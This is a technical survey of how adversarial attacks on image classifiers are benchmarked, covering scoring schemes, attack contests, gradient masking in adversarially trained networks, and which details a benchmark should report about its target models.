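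The two attacks' results are not independent, because both attacks used the same images, so it is better to compare them image by image. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, both attacks fail on 2, A alone fails on another 2, and B alone fails on 5. Only the seven images on which one attack fails and the other succeeds help show which is stronger. If A and B were equally strong, each of those seven would be as likely to favour one as the other. Seven fair coin tosses split 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time, so the result is little evidence that A is stronger.

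Testing more images reduces the standard error only slowly. If the failure rates stayed the same, the difference would reach two standard errors at about 3,100 images. Even then, no attack could outperform B by more than 0.7 points.

BlackboxBench checks for this kind of sampling error. Its ImageNet query tests use 1,000 images, one from each class, so it draws five such sets at random and compares the results by their mean and standard deviation. It concludes that one set is diverse enough to represent an attack's performance. This supports relying on one set for large differences, but a gap of three images could still be sampling error.

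### Measuring distance or queries instead

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.05 and one of size 0.49 count equally toward the success rate. Suppose the benchmark also records the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds for each image, and the median is 0.12 for A and 0.18 for B. Both medians are far below the budget of 0.5, so the success rates at that budget don't reflect the difference. With the same target and images but a budget of 0.15, A might succeed on 70% of images and B on 35%, a difference of 35 points with a standard error of about 2.

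The median distance is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. It suits minimum-norm attacks such as FMN, which look for the nearest adversarial image and have no fixed budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting distance for any attack without a budget, since its success rate should always be 100%. With unlimited changes, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A lower success rate indicates a fault in the attack.

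Query attacks can also be compared by the number of queries they need. If attack A needs 400 queries per image and attack B needs 1,600, A is more efficient even if both eventually succeed every time. BlackboxBench therefore reports the success rate together with the average and median number of queries.

The average query count over successful attacks alone can mislead. Suppose one attack fools the target on 90 of 100 images, using 100 queries each, and fails on the rest. A second attack matches it on those 90 and also fools the target on the other 10, using 2,000 queries each. The second attack averages 290 queries against 100 for the first, so it looks nearly three times slower. The median is 100 for both. Only the success rate shows that the second attack is better, so readers need to consider all three numbers together.

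### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench turns the distances into a single score that allows comparison across targets. It works in five stages.

1. **Choose the targets.** The CIFAR-10 set has one naturally trained network and four defended ones. The ImageNet set has one naturally trained network and three adversarially trained ones.

2. **Run every attack with the same limit on computation.** Each attack may make at most 2,000 passes through the target per image, counting predictions and gradient computations separately. This allows 1,000 steps for an attack that uses one of each per step. A wrapper around the target counts the passes. When the limit is reached, it returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can make no more progress. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation seen at any point, because some implementations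 return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD needs a search to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. AttackBench runs the attack at a starting budget, doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success, and then repeatedly splits the remaining interval to narrow down the answer. The search uses ten runs, which share the 2,000 passes.

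3. **Compare each attack with the pooled best attack.** For every image, the pooled best attack, a*, takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. The score that measures how close an attack comes to a* on one target is its local optimality.

4. **Average over the targets.** The result is the attack's global optimality.

5. **Rank the attacks**, separately for each norm.

Local optimality uses a curve of accuracy against budget. Let ρₐ(ε) be the target's accuracy when attack a has budget ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, ρ, and falls as the budget grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner and leaves a smaller area underneath:

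Area(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

where ε₀ is the smallest budget at which a* leaves no image correctly classified. The areas themselves are not comparable between targets, since a target with higher clean accuracy starts from a higher point. Local optimality corrects for this by measuring how much of the rectangle ρ · ε₀ each attack removes:

LO(a) = ( ρ·ε₀ − Area(a) ) / ( ρ·ε₀ − Area(a*) )

It equals 1 if a matches the pooled best attack on every image and 0 if a never succeeds within ε₀. Global optimality is the plain average over the M targets:

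GO(a) = (1/M) · Σ LO(a on target m)

Three images are enough to see how this works. The target classifies all of them correctly, so ρ = 1. The smallest distances found by any attack are 1, 2 and 3, which makes ε₀ = 3. Attack a finds distances of 1, 3 and 5. The area under each curve is the average distance, with anything above ε₀ cut back to ε₀. For a* this is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, and for a it is (1 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.33. The local optimality of a is

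(3 − 2.33) / (3 − 2) = 0.67

although both attacks have a success rate of 100% when the distance is unlimited.

The formula is sensitive to outliers. Suppose a fourth image is very hard to change, and both a and a* need a distance of 30. Now ε₀ = 30, and the areas are 9.75 for a and 9 for a*. The local optimality of a becomes 20.25/21 = 0.96. The attack is no better on the first three images, but the outlier raises ε₀ so much that the attack's shortfall looks small. Equally poor attacks on two targets can therefore get different scores.

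The pooled best attack is also limited by its members, which all use gradients. On a target that masks its gradients, every member might miss the same nearby adversarial images. An attack could then score close to 1 even if the distances it finds are much larger than the smallest possible.

### One attack, five targets

The ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of target affects these scores. The certified network comes from a 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues. The gradient-masking network uses *k*-winners-take-all, which sets all but the *k* largest values in a layer to zero. One adversarially trained network comes from Stutz and colleagues, who aimed for robustness to unfamiliar attacks, and the other comes from Wang and colleagues, who added a large amount of generated training data. The table gives local optimality as a percentage for eight of the 21 implementations that Cinà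 and colleagues tested. Each of these eight had a success rate of at least 91% on every target when the distance was unlimited.

| Implementation | Naturally trained | Certified | Gradient masking | Adversarially trained (Stutz) | Adversarially trained (Wang) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD, AdvLib | 96 | 91 | 90 | 93 | 97 | 93 |
| APGD-ℓ1, original | 96 | 83 | 91 | 89 | 97 | 91 |
| FMN, original | 97 | 75 | 91 | 94 | 95 | 90 |
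| APGDt, original | 88 | 81 | 93 | 68 | 97 | 85 |
| EAD, Foolbox | 82 | 61 | 83 | 48 | 86 | 72 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 97 | 55 | 17 | 87 | 96 | 70 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 83 | 74 | 2 | 90 | 88 | 67 |
| APGD, ART | 12 | 33 | 37 | 42 | 3 | 25 |

A naturally trained target can be enough to reveal a flaw in an attack's implementation if the benchmark measures distance and not only success rate. On the naturally trained target, 11 of the 21 implementations had a success rate of 100%, but their scores ranged from 12 to 97. The ART library's version of APGD scored lowest, while the original APGD-ℓ1 scored 96. Cinà and colleagues traced the problem to a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, while the original uses one, and the extra starts use up the allowed passes before the search can reach small budgets.

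The naturally trained target alone was not enough to detect ALMA's weakness. ALMA ties for the best score on that network, at 97, and scores 96 on Wang's adversarially trained one, but it drops to 55 on the certified network and 17 on the gradient-masking network. FAB drops even further, from 83 to 2. A benchmark with only the naturally trained target would have made ALMA look like a good choice for testing new defences, including ones on which it performs very badly.

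Adding Wang's adversarially trained network would barely have helped, because all eight implementations score within nine points of their scores on the naturally trained network. The certified and gradient-masking networks changed the results much more, so in this set the variety of defences mattered more than the contrast between natural and adversarial training. Stutz's network supports this conclusion, since it is also adversarially trained but EAD scores 48 on it and 86 on Wang's.

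This evidence is limited because the set has only one certified network and one gradient-masking network, and the five networks differ in more than their defences. ALMA ran almost fifty times faster on the certified network than on the naturally trained one, which suggests that the certified network is much smaller. Its size might partly explain its lower scores.

A more likely explanation for FAB's failure on the gradient-masking network is that FAB relies on a linear approximation of the classifier around the current image. It steps towards the place where this approximation puts the boundary between two classes. *k*-winners-take-all makes a network's output jump when a different set of values becomes the largest, so a linear approximation is a poor guide to the boundary. DeepFool, an older attack that relies on the same approximation, fails in the same way. In the ℓ2 tests, Foolbox's version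 of DeepFool scores 67 on the naturally trained network and about 1 on the gradient-masking one.

Some entries in the published tables are also hard to reconcile with the formula. An attack that never succeeds should score 0, but the idle TorchAttacks code described above has an ℓ2 score of 66 on the naturally trained network. The scores of attacks with very low success rates are therefore best ignored.

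### What the average hides

EAD and ALMA have almost the same mean score, 72 and 70, but perform very differently across targets. EAD is mediocre on most targets but never scores below 48, while ALMA is nearly as good as the pooled best attack on two targets and almost useless on another. Someone attacking a naturally trained network should choose ALMA. Against an unfamiliar defence, an attack's lowest score is more useful than its mean, so EAD would be safer than ALMA, and PDPGD, whose lowest score is 90, would be safer still.

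The mean also depends on which targets the benchmark includes. Without the gradient-masking network, ALMA's mean would be 84. Without the certified network as well, it would be 93, two points behind PDPGD. AttackBench's ImageNet set includes neither type of network, and there ALMA ranks fourth under the ℓ1 norm with a global optimality of 92.5%, while on CIFAR-10 it is not in the top five. The two datasets differ in more than their targets, so these defences may not explain the whole change, but based on the CIFAR-10 scores, they could explain most of it.

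An attack with a low mean can still be worth including in a combination, because it may fail on four targets but find adversarial examples on the fifth that the other attacks miss. APGDt has a mean of 85, eight points below PDPGD, but it has the highest score on the gradient-masking network. No single attack matched the pooled best attack on every target, which is also a reason to combine them.

### Contests that change or hide the targets

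Even when a benchmark's targets are varied, researchers who know what they are can adjust an attack's step size, loss and starting points until it does well on those particular networks. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges guarded against this by hiding the weights of one network. Two later contests changed or hid the whole set of targets.

In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, participants submitted both attacks and defences, and each side's entries served as the test for the other. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, describe the rules. The images came from 200 classes and measured 64 × 64 pixels. An attack could send a target up to 1,000 queries per image and received only the predicted label. Its score was the median ℓ2 distance over all test images and the five best defences at the time:

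AttackScore(a) = median of d(image, model), over all images and the top five models

A lower score was better for an attack. If an attack failed on an image, the organisers used the distance from that image to a plain grey one. A defence's score was the median, over images, of the smallest distance that any of the five best attacks found, and a higher score was better.

The organisers supplied a naturally trained ResNet-18 as one of three baseline models, but it would affect an attack's score only if it ranked among the five best defences. All three winning defences used adversarial training. Success against an easy target therefore did not improve an attack's score, and scoring by distance kept the scores from reaching a ceiling.

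This scoring is circular because the best attacks depend on the best defences, and vice versa. The organisers therefore held periodic elimination rounds. They ran all attacks against all defences on 10 images, kept the better half of each, repeated this with 20 images, and continued until ten of each remained. A full test on 200 secret images then determined the top five. With 100 attacks and 100 defences, testing every pair in full would have taken up to 925 days on one graphics processor, while the elimination rounds took at most 82.

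There were two such rounds during the contest and a final round with 500 images that nobody had seen. Participants could make five submissions a day and see the scores, so they could still tune an attack to the current top five. They could not be sure that the final round would use the same five.

The median limits the influence of any single target, but it also hides some failures. If an attack failed completely on two of the five defences, 40% of its distances would take the worst value, and its score would equal the 83rd percentile of its distances on the other three. The failures would worsen the score, but by the same amount whether the attack had narrowly missed on those two defences or had never come close.

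Participants can still learn what defences tend to have in common when the targets change. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, whose entry came second among attacks that aim at a chosen class, noticed that the previous year's winning defences had removed fine detail from images, so they used smooth, blotchy noise that such filtering would leave intact. A contest should encourage this kind of fitting because it applies to defences that the attacker has never seen.

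*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest held with the CVPR conference in 2021, which had more than 1,600 teams. In the first stage, white-box attacks ran against 15 published models, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. The best 100 teams went on to a second stage with 15 different models, whose identity the organisers kept secret. The attacks from the best 20 teams then ran on the same secret models with ten times as many images, 10,000 from each dataset.

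All 30 models were adversarially trained. The organisers said they chose such models because they were the strongest defences available, their predictions involved no randomness, and their gradients could always be computed. This excluded the easy naturally trained targets, but also the kinds of defence on which ALMA and FAB fail in AttackBench.

The score was the average misclassification rate over models and images, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet:

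Score(A) = (1/|M|) Σ over models (1/|D|) Σ over images 1[ model's answer on A(x) ≠ y ]

An attack could use on average no more than 100 gradient computations and 200 predictions per image.

These targets left more room for improvement than a naturally trained network would have. The BorderLine team reported a first-stage score of 46.18 with plain PGD, 51.76 with the diversified starting points of Tashiro and colleagues, and 52.40 after further changes, a total gain of 6.2 points. On the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 3.5%, so a later attack could have gained at most 3.5 points.

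But success rates reach a ceiling on robust targets too, near 50% instead of 100%. The third-placed team, S3L, estimated that about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% almost impossible, so the contest was decided by the remaining 10%. The final scores of the top six teams ran from 50.887 to 51.104, a difference of about 325 results out of 150,000 (15 models with 10,000 images each). The fifth and sixth teams differed by one or two results.

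It is hard to tell how much the secret models prevented teams from fitting their attacks to the known models. Each of the top six teams scored between 1.3 and 1.7 points lower in the second stage than in the first. If some teams had fitted their attacks much more than others, their scores should have fallen further. The similar drops suggest that the secret models were somewhat harder to attack, although all six teams may have fitted their attacks to the same degree. Among these six, BorderLine fell from second in the first stage to fourth in the final, and S3L rose from fifth to third, but the margins were so small that this could easily have happened without any fitting.

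An attack can also adapt to secret models while it runs. The second-placed entry, by Yunrui Yu and Xitong Gao, who had never seen the models, began with a ten-step test of each one. If switching to attacks on specific wrong classes sharply lowered the model's accuracy, the entry spent its remaining steps on the nine most promising wrong classes. Otherwise it continued with a general attack.

### The undefended baseline in a defence contest

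When a benchmark fixes the attacks and participants submit defences, a naturally trained network shows whether the attacks are strong enough to test those defences. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, provided human judges agreed on what it showed. A model could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake would count as a defeat.

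Before the contest proper, there was a warm-up with three fixed attacks. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs and respects an ℓ∞ budget. The Boundary attack sees only the predicted label and moves along the border between the classes towards the original image. The spatial attack tries a grid of rotations and shifts. The scoreboard of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* lists two undefended ResNets. Their accuracy, measured on the 80% of images on which each model was most confident, was:

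| Undefended network | Clean images | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Trained on additional bird and bicycle photographs | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

SPSA and the Boundary attack clearly work, since both networks lose almost all their accuracy. The spatial attack is a much weaker test. A new defence with 95% accuracy under it would be less than three points better than an undefended network. The later TRADESv2 entry reached 99.5% under the spatial attack and 95.0% under the Boundary attack, which are gains of 7 and 91 points over the undefended network trained on ImageNet. Without that baseline, the spatial result would look like the greater achievement.

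The spatial result also depends on which undefended network is the baseline. The two undefended networks differ by 43 points, perhaps because ImageNet training exposed one of them to far more varied pictures. With only one of them as the baseline, the same attack could have looked either nearly harmless or fairly strong.

Breaking a naturally trained model shows only that an attack works on ordinary networks. A defence may survive the same attack without being robust, and Brown and colleagues built a defence that demonstrates this. It adds a little random noise to the image and reports 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, so the Boundary attack can't follow it. The rounding hides the small changes in confidence that SPSA uses to estimate gradients. Both attacks fail completely, although the underlying network is as vulnerable as before.

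## Why adversarially trained targets are not interchangeable

Brown and colleagues masked their network's weaknesses on purpose, but adversarial training can do the same by accident. Some adversarially trained networks score well only because their gradients mislead the attacker, while others really do classify many of the nearby images correctly. The difference depends largely on which perturbed images the network saw in training:

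| Training method | Source of the perturbed images | What the network resists | What still fools it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | One gradient step on the network itself | White-box single-step attacks | Multi-step attacks and many transferred images |
| Ensemble | One gradient step on the network itself or on another, fixed network | Simple transfer attacks as well | White-box multi-step attacks and better transfer attacks |
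| Multi-step (PGD) | Several gradient steps on the network itself | White-box multi-step attacks, on a large share of images | Larger budgets and other kinds of change |

Papers call all of these networks "adversarially trained".

### Single-step training and gradient masking

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio trained an Inception v3, a common ImageNet network, on images from a single-step attack called Step-LL. It resembles FGSM, but moves the image towards the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

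x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The adversarially trained network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Since multi-step attacks rarely transferred between models, its developers concluded that it should be safe from attackers who lacked access to its weights.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* shows that a network trained on single-step adversarial images can reach a low loss without becoming robust. Its loss surface can instead bend so sharply around each image that a single gradient step no longer produces an image that fools it. The training objective rewards both outcomes equally.

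An invented example with one pixel shows the second case. The pixel may move by up to 8 in either direction. The loss is 1.2 at −8 and 1.0 at the original value, dips to 0.9 at +1, and then climbs to 5.0 at +8. At the original value, the loss rises to the left, so FGSM moves the pixel to −8 and reaches a loss of only 1.2. An attack that starts from +4, where the loss rises to the right, reaches 5.0.

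To look for this effect, Tramèr and his co-authors ran Step-LL on several ImageNet networks and tested every network on the images crafted on each of the others. They used 10,000 test images and a budget of 16/256. Two of the targets were Inception v3 networks, one naturally trained and the other the single-step network described above. Both misclassify 22.0% of unaltered images. Their error rates under attack were:

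| Attack | Naturally trained target | Single-step trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Step-LL on the target itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL on a naturally trained Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Step-LL on a naturally trained Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| Random step, then Step-LL on the target itself | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps on the target itself | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The white-box attack was far more effective than the transfer attack on the naturally trained target, but almost ten points less effective on the single-step adversarially trained target. An attacker with the weights can also run the transfer attack, so having the weights cannot make a target harder to fool. A white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack has therefore missed some adversarial images.

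The attack with a random step confirms this. It uses half the perturbation budget on a step in a random direction and the other half on a step along the gradient computed from the new point. With only one gradient computation, it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also beat the attack with two gradient steps, so for this network the gradient at the original image was a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

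The single-step adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average than the naturally trained network, but they pointed in the wrong direction. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.02 for the single-step network and 0.13 for the naturally trained one.

Images crafted on the single-step network were also weaker against other models. They caused a 31.1% error rate on the naturally trained Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images crafted on the naturally trained Inception v3. The training had therefore made the attack produce weaker images, as well as teaching the network to classify one kind of perturbed image.

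### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbed images from other networks, whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can distort its own gradients but not theirs. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Pick a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
2. Run Step-LL on the source and replace half of the batch with the perturbed images.
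3. Update the weights of the network in training.

Three networks from this work became standard targets. Inc-v3ens3 is an Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks, Inc-v3ens4 is an Inception v3 trained with three, and IncRes-v2ens is an Inception ResNet v2 trained with two. The digit after "ens" counts the sources of perturbed images, including the network itself. Each target is a single network, although "ens" stands for "ensemble".

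The evaluation used surrogates that had played no part in the training. The last column gives the highest error rate that any of the transfer attacks caused:

| Training of the Inception v3 | Unaltered images | White-box Step-LL | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
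| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

A benchmark that used only white-box Step-LL would rank the single-step network first, even though that network comes behind both ensemble-trained networks under transfer attacks. Adding a third fixed network barely improved resistance to transfer, which suggests that the main benefit comes from using any outside gradients rather than from using many sources.

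Ensemble adversarial training did not make networks robust to white-box attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that multi-step and random-start attacks caused about the same error rates on these networks as on the network trained with single-step attacks. The method's stated aim was to resist attackers without access to the weights, so this result isn't a failure of the method, but it matters to anyone who uses the networks as examples of robust models.

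### The sudden failure of fast training

PGD training avoids most of this masking, but it is slow. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived single-step training as a faster substitute. Its method starts each FGSM step from a random point in the allowed region and clips the result to the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, training this way took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups.

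They tested the networks with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The first two networks have almost the same clean accuracy, and a description such as "trained with FGSM at 8/255" fits both, but one of them has no robustness.

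Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It can happen within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). In one run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored only FGSM would have seen a sudden improvement. The network's gradients also stopped pointing in similar directions across the allowed region, so this is another case of gradient masking.

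Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the network to perturbations from the whole allowed region, whereas plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to full-budget changes. The resulting network was just as robust, with 50.64% accuracy under PGD attack compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

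They argue instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and that gradients are more reliable over short distances. At a budget of 8/255, the recommended random-start method produces perturbations about as long, in the ℓ2 norm, as plain FGSM steps of 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that smaller step and no randomness reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random-start method. Both runs stopped before any collapse.

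*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a third account, in which the random start helps the network recover each time a collapse begins. Training without a random start also produced a robust network when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes the mechanism as still inadequately explained.

The random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Two checkpoints from the same training run can therefore have very different robustness, so a benchmark has to test the exact weights it uses.

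### The NIPS 2017 competition

The ensemble-trained networks became popular in large part through a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow et al., 2018) describes its three tracks: attacks that aim to cause any error (91 entries in the final round), attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class (65), and defences (107).

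Participants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. An attack received images and a budget but not the identity of the defence, and it could not query any defence. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew an ℓ∞ budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and they clipped any image that exceeded it. A program had 500 seconds per batch.

A defence scored its average accuracy over the set A of attacks and the N images:

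Score(d) = (1/(|A|·N)) Σ over attacks Σ over images 1[ d(a(x)) = y ]

The organisers likewise scored attacks that aimed to cause any error by their average success rate across the defences. After the contest, they also computed a worst-case score, which for a defence is its accuracy under the most damaging attack.

Participants developed their programs on 1,000 public images, and the final round used 5,000 secret ones. The organisers collected photographs that had not appeared in any public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This labelling method probably favoured images that are easy for ordinary networks. IncRes-v2ens classified 97.9% of the unaltered images correctly in the first development round, compared with 79.8% on the usual ImageNet test images.

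The average and worst-case scores gave very different pictures of the defences:

| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL, a denoiser in front of the classifier | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim, random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes, random changes to the image | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| IncRes-v2ens, the organisers' baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

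The average includes many weak attacks, so a defence could win with almost no protection against the strongest ones. The entry with the highest worst-case score ranked only 24th.

IncRes-v2ens led the first development round, scoring 95.3% against the attacks of that time. Its developers then released the weights, which let entrants build both white-box attacks and defences on it. Most of the final defences were built on it, including the entries by iyswim and Moraes. Its score fell to 77.3%, probably because of both the released weights and better attacks. At least one submitted attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1.9%.

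### From competition baselines to standard targets

TSAIL also won both attack tracks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe its method, which adds a running sum of past gradients to a multi-step attack:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

With μ = 0, this is an ordinary multi-step attack. With μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally, so the direction changes less from step to step. This makes the attack less likely to stop at a loss peak that only the surrogate has.

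The experiments used four naturally trained networks and the three ensemble-trained ones, with a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 test images that every network had classified correctly. Adversarial images crafted on a single naturally trained network fooled the ensemble-trained ones at most 26.1% of the time. Images crafted on the other six networks at once fooled Inc-v3ens4 40.3% of the time, Inc-v3ens3 37.6% and IncRes-v2ens 23.3%.

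These were strong transfer results in 2017, but the surrogates had a lot in common with the target. The surrogates for the 40.3% result included Inc-v3ens3, which has the same architecture as the target and was trained using two of the target's three fixed networks.

The paper used "adversarially trained models" as shorthand for the three targets. This caused no confusion there because the paper had explained what they were, but later papers kept the name and often left out the explanation.

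Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, used four surrogates, all naturally trained, and got much higher success rates. They noticed that defended and naturally trained networks relied on different parts of an image, and looked for perturbations that depended less on exact position. Their attack approximates averaging the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image by computing one gradient and blurring it with a 15 × 15 filter, which adds almost no computation.

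With a budget of 16/255 and the competition's 1,000 public images, the best version fooled eight defences on an average of 82% of images, compared with 62% for the same attack without the blurring. The eight defences were the three ensemble-trained networks, the competition's top three entries and two methods that clean up the image before classifying it.

Neither experiment included a PGD-trained network, so we can't infer from either result how well such networks resist transfer attacks. Ensemble training uses single-step perturbations from a few particular sources, so a smoother perturbation from a new method can be quite unlike those the network was trained on. PGD training instead searches the whole allowed region for the most harmful perturbation, whatever its source.

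Robust accuracy also limits how far transfer attacks can lower accuracy, because no attack within the budget can push accuracy below it. The competition showed that robust accuracy was at most 1.9% for IncRes-v2ens, so transfer attacks had room to lower accuracy almost to zero. Years of white-box attacks on the PGD-trained network in the CIFAR-10 challenge have not pushed its accuracy below 44.00%.

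The perturbation budget of 16/255 is another obstacle, because robust ImageNet models are commonly trained for 4/255. Even a high success rate at 16/255 against such a model would be weak evidence about its robustness within 4/255.

### Robustness and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues give a way to separate real robustness from attacks that fail. They define a model's obscurity to an attack f as

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

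where L is the average loss under the worst allowed perturbations and L̂ is the average loss under the perturbations that f finds. If the loss is the error rate, obscurity is the share of images on which a harmful perturbation exists but f misses it. Any stronger attack gives a lower bound on L and therefore on the obscurity.

They applied stronger attacks to several defences, including the competition's top two:

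| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | below 10% |
| TSAIL's denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | below 1% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | no lower result |

PixelDefend moves each image towards nearby images to which a generative model assigns a higher probability, then classifies the result. This takes many small steps, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through them. The original evaluation therefore relied partly on FGSM images crafted on the undefended classifier.

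Uesato and colleagues attacked the whole system with SPSA, which needs only its outputs. SPSA adds a random pattern v of plus and minus signs to the image, subtracts the same pattern from another copy, and compares the losses:

g = v · (L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)) / 2δ

Averaging many such estimates gives the direction to move. Because δ is finite, the method can also step over small bumps that mislead a gradient. Based on the result, PixelDefend's obscurity to transferred FGSM is at least 65 points.

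Because the denoiser is differentiable, the group treated it and the classifier as one network and ran ordinary PGD on it. The earlier "white-box" test had crafted images on the classifier alone. Under the combined attack, the competition's winning defence lost all its accuracy at half the smallest perturbation budget in the contest.

The PGD-trained network held up much better. Its accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is good evidence that the network's obscurity is low, but not that it is zero. Later attacks on the CIFAR-10 challenge network showed that its obscurity to a single run of PGD was at least three percentage points.

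### The 2017 targets in papers of 2025 and 2026

Many transfer papers still use the competition's networks and images:

- *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) uses the three ensemble-trained networks as its only adversarially trained models.
- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) combines ensemble-trained networks with the competition's top three defences and several other methods.
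- *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) averages its results over six "defense models". Two of them, Inception v4 and Inception ResNet v2, are ordinary naturally trained networks, which makes the average hard to interpret.
- *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes Inc-v3ens3 as an ensemble of three Inception v3 networks, although it is a single network. It also traces the competition's images to the ImageNet dataset of 2012, whereas the organisers had collected new ones.

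Keeping the old targets lets researchers compare new attacks with earlier ones, but a higher success rate on those targets mainly shows progress against a defence already known to fail under white-box attack.

Other recent work uses the same images with different networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, uses one adversarially trained model and four other defences, including TSAIL's denoiser. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (Liang and Pun, 2026) tests four recent defences based on adversarial training. Transfer attacks with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 succeeded against these on only 12.1% of images on average. The 2019 experiment used different surrogates and budgets, so the targets may not account for the whole gap between 12.1% and 82%, but the gap is far too large to treat the two sets of targets as equivalent.

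### What to state about an adversarially trained target

A benchmark should publish the exact weights of each adversarially trained target and state:

- **The training attack.** This includes the number of gradient steps, the step size, the starting point and the networks that supplied the gradients. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the starting point alone separated 0% from 44% accuracy under PGD.
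- **The training budget.** Their ImageNet network for a budget of 2/255 had 60.9% clean accuracy and 43.4% accuracy under PGD at that budget. For 4/255, the figures were 55.5% and 30.2%. Both are "FGSM-trained ImageNet models", but neither pair of figures describes the other network.
- **The norm.** Kurakin and colleagues warn that adversarial training tends to fit the particular region of perturbations used in training. A network trained for small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.
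- **Any extra training data.** Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted in 2020 that only methods using additional unlabelled images had clearly improved on standard PGD training. Two networks with the same training attack and budget can therefore differ in robustness because of their data.
- **Robust accuracy measured by someone other than the developers.** The measurement should name the attack and budget, and include white-box attacks on the complete system, such as AutoAttack, as well as transfer and query attacks that can reveal gradient masking. For the three ensemble-trained networks, this figure would have warned later users that they were not robust to white-box attacks.

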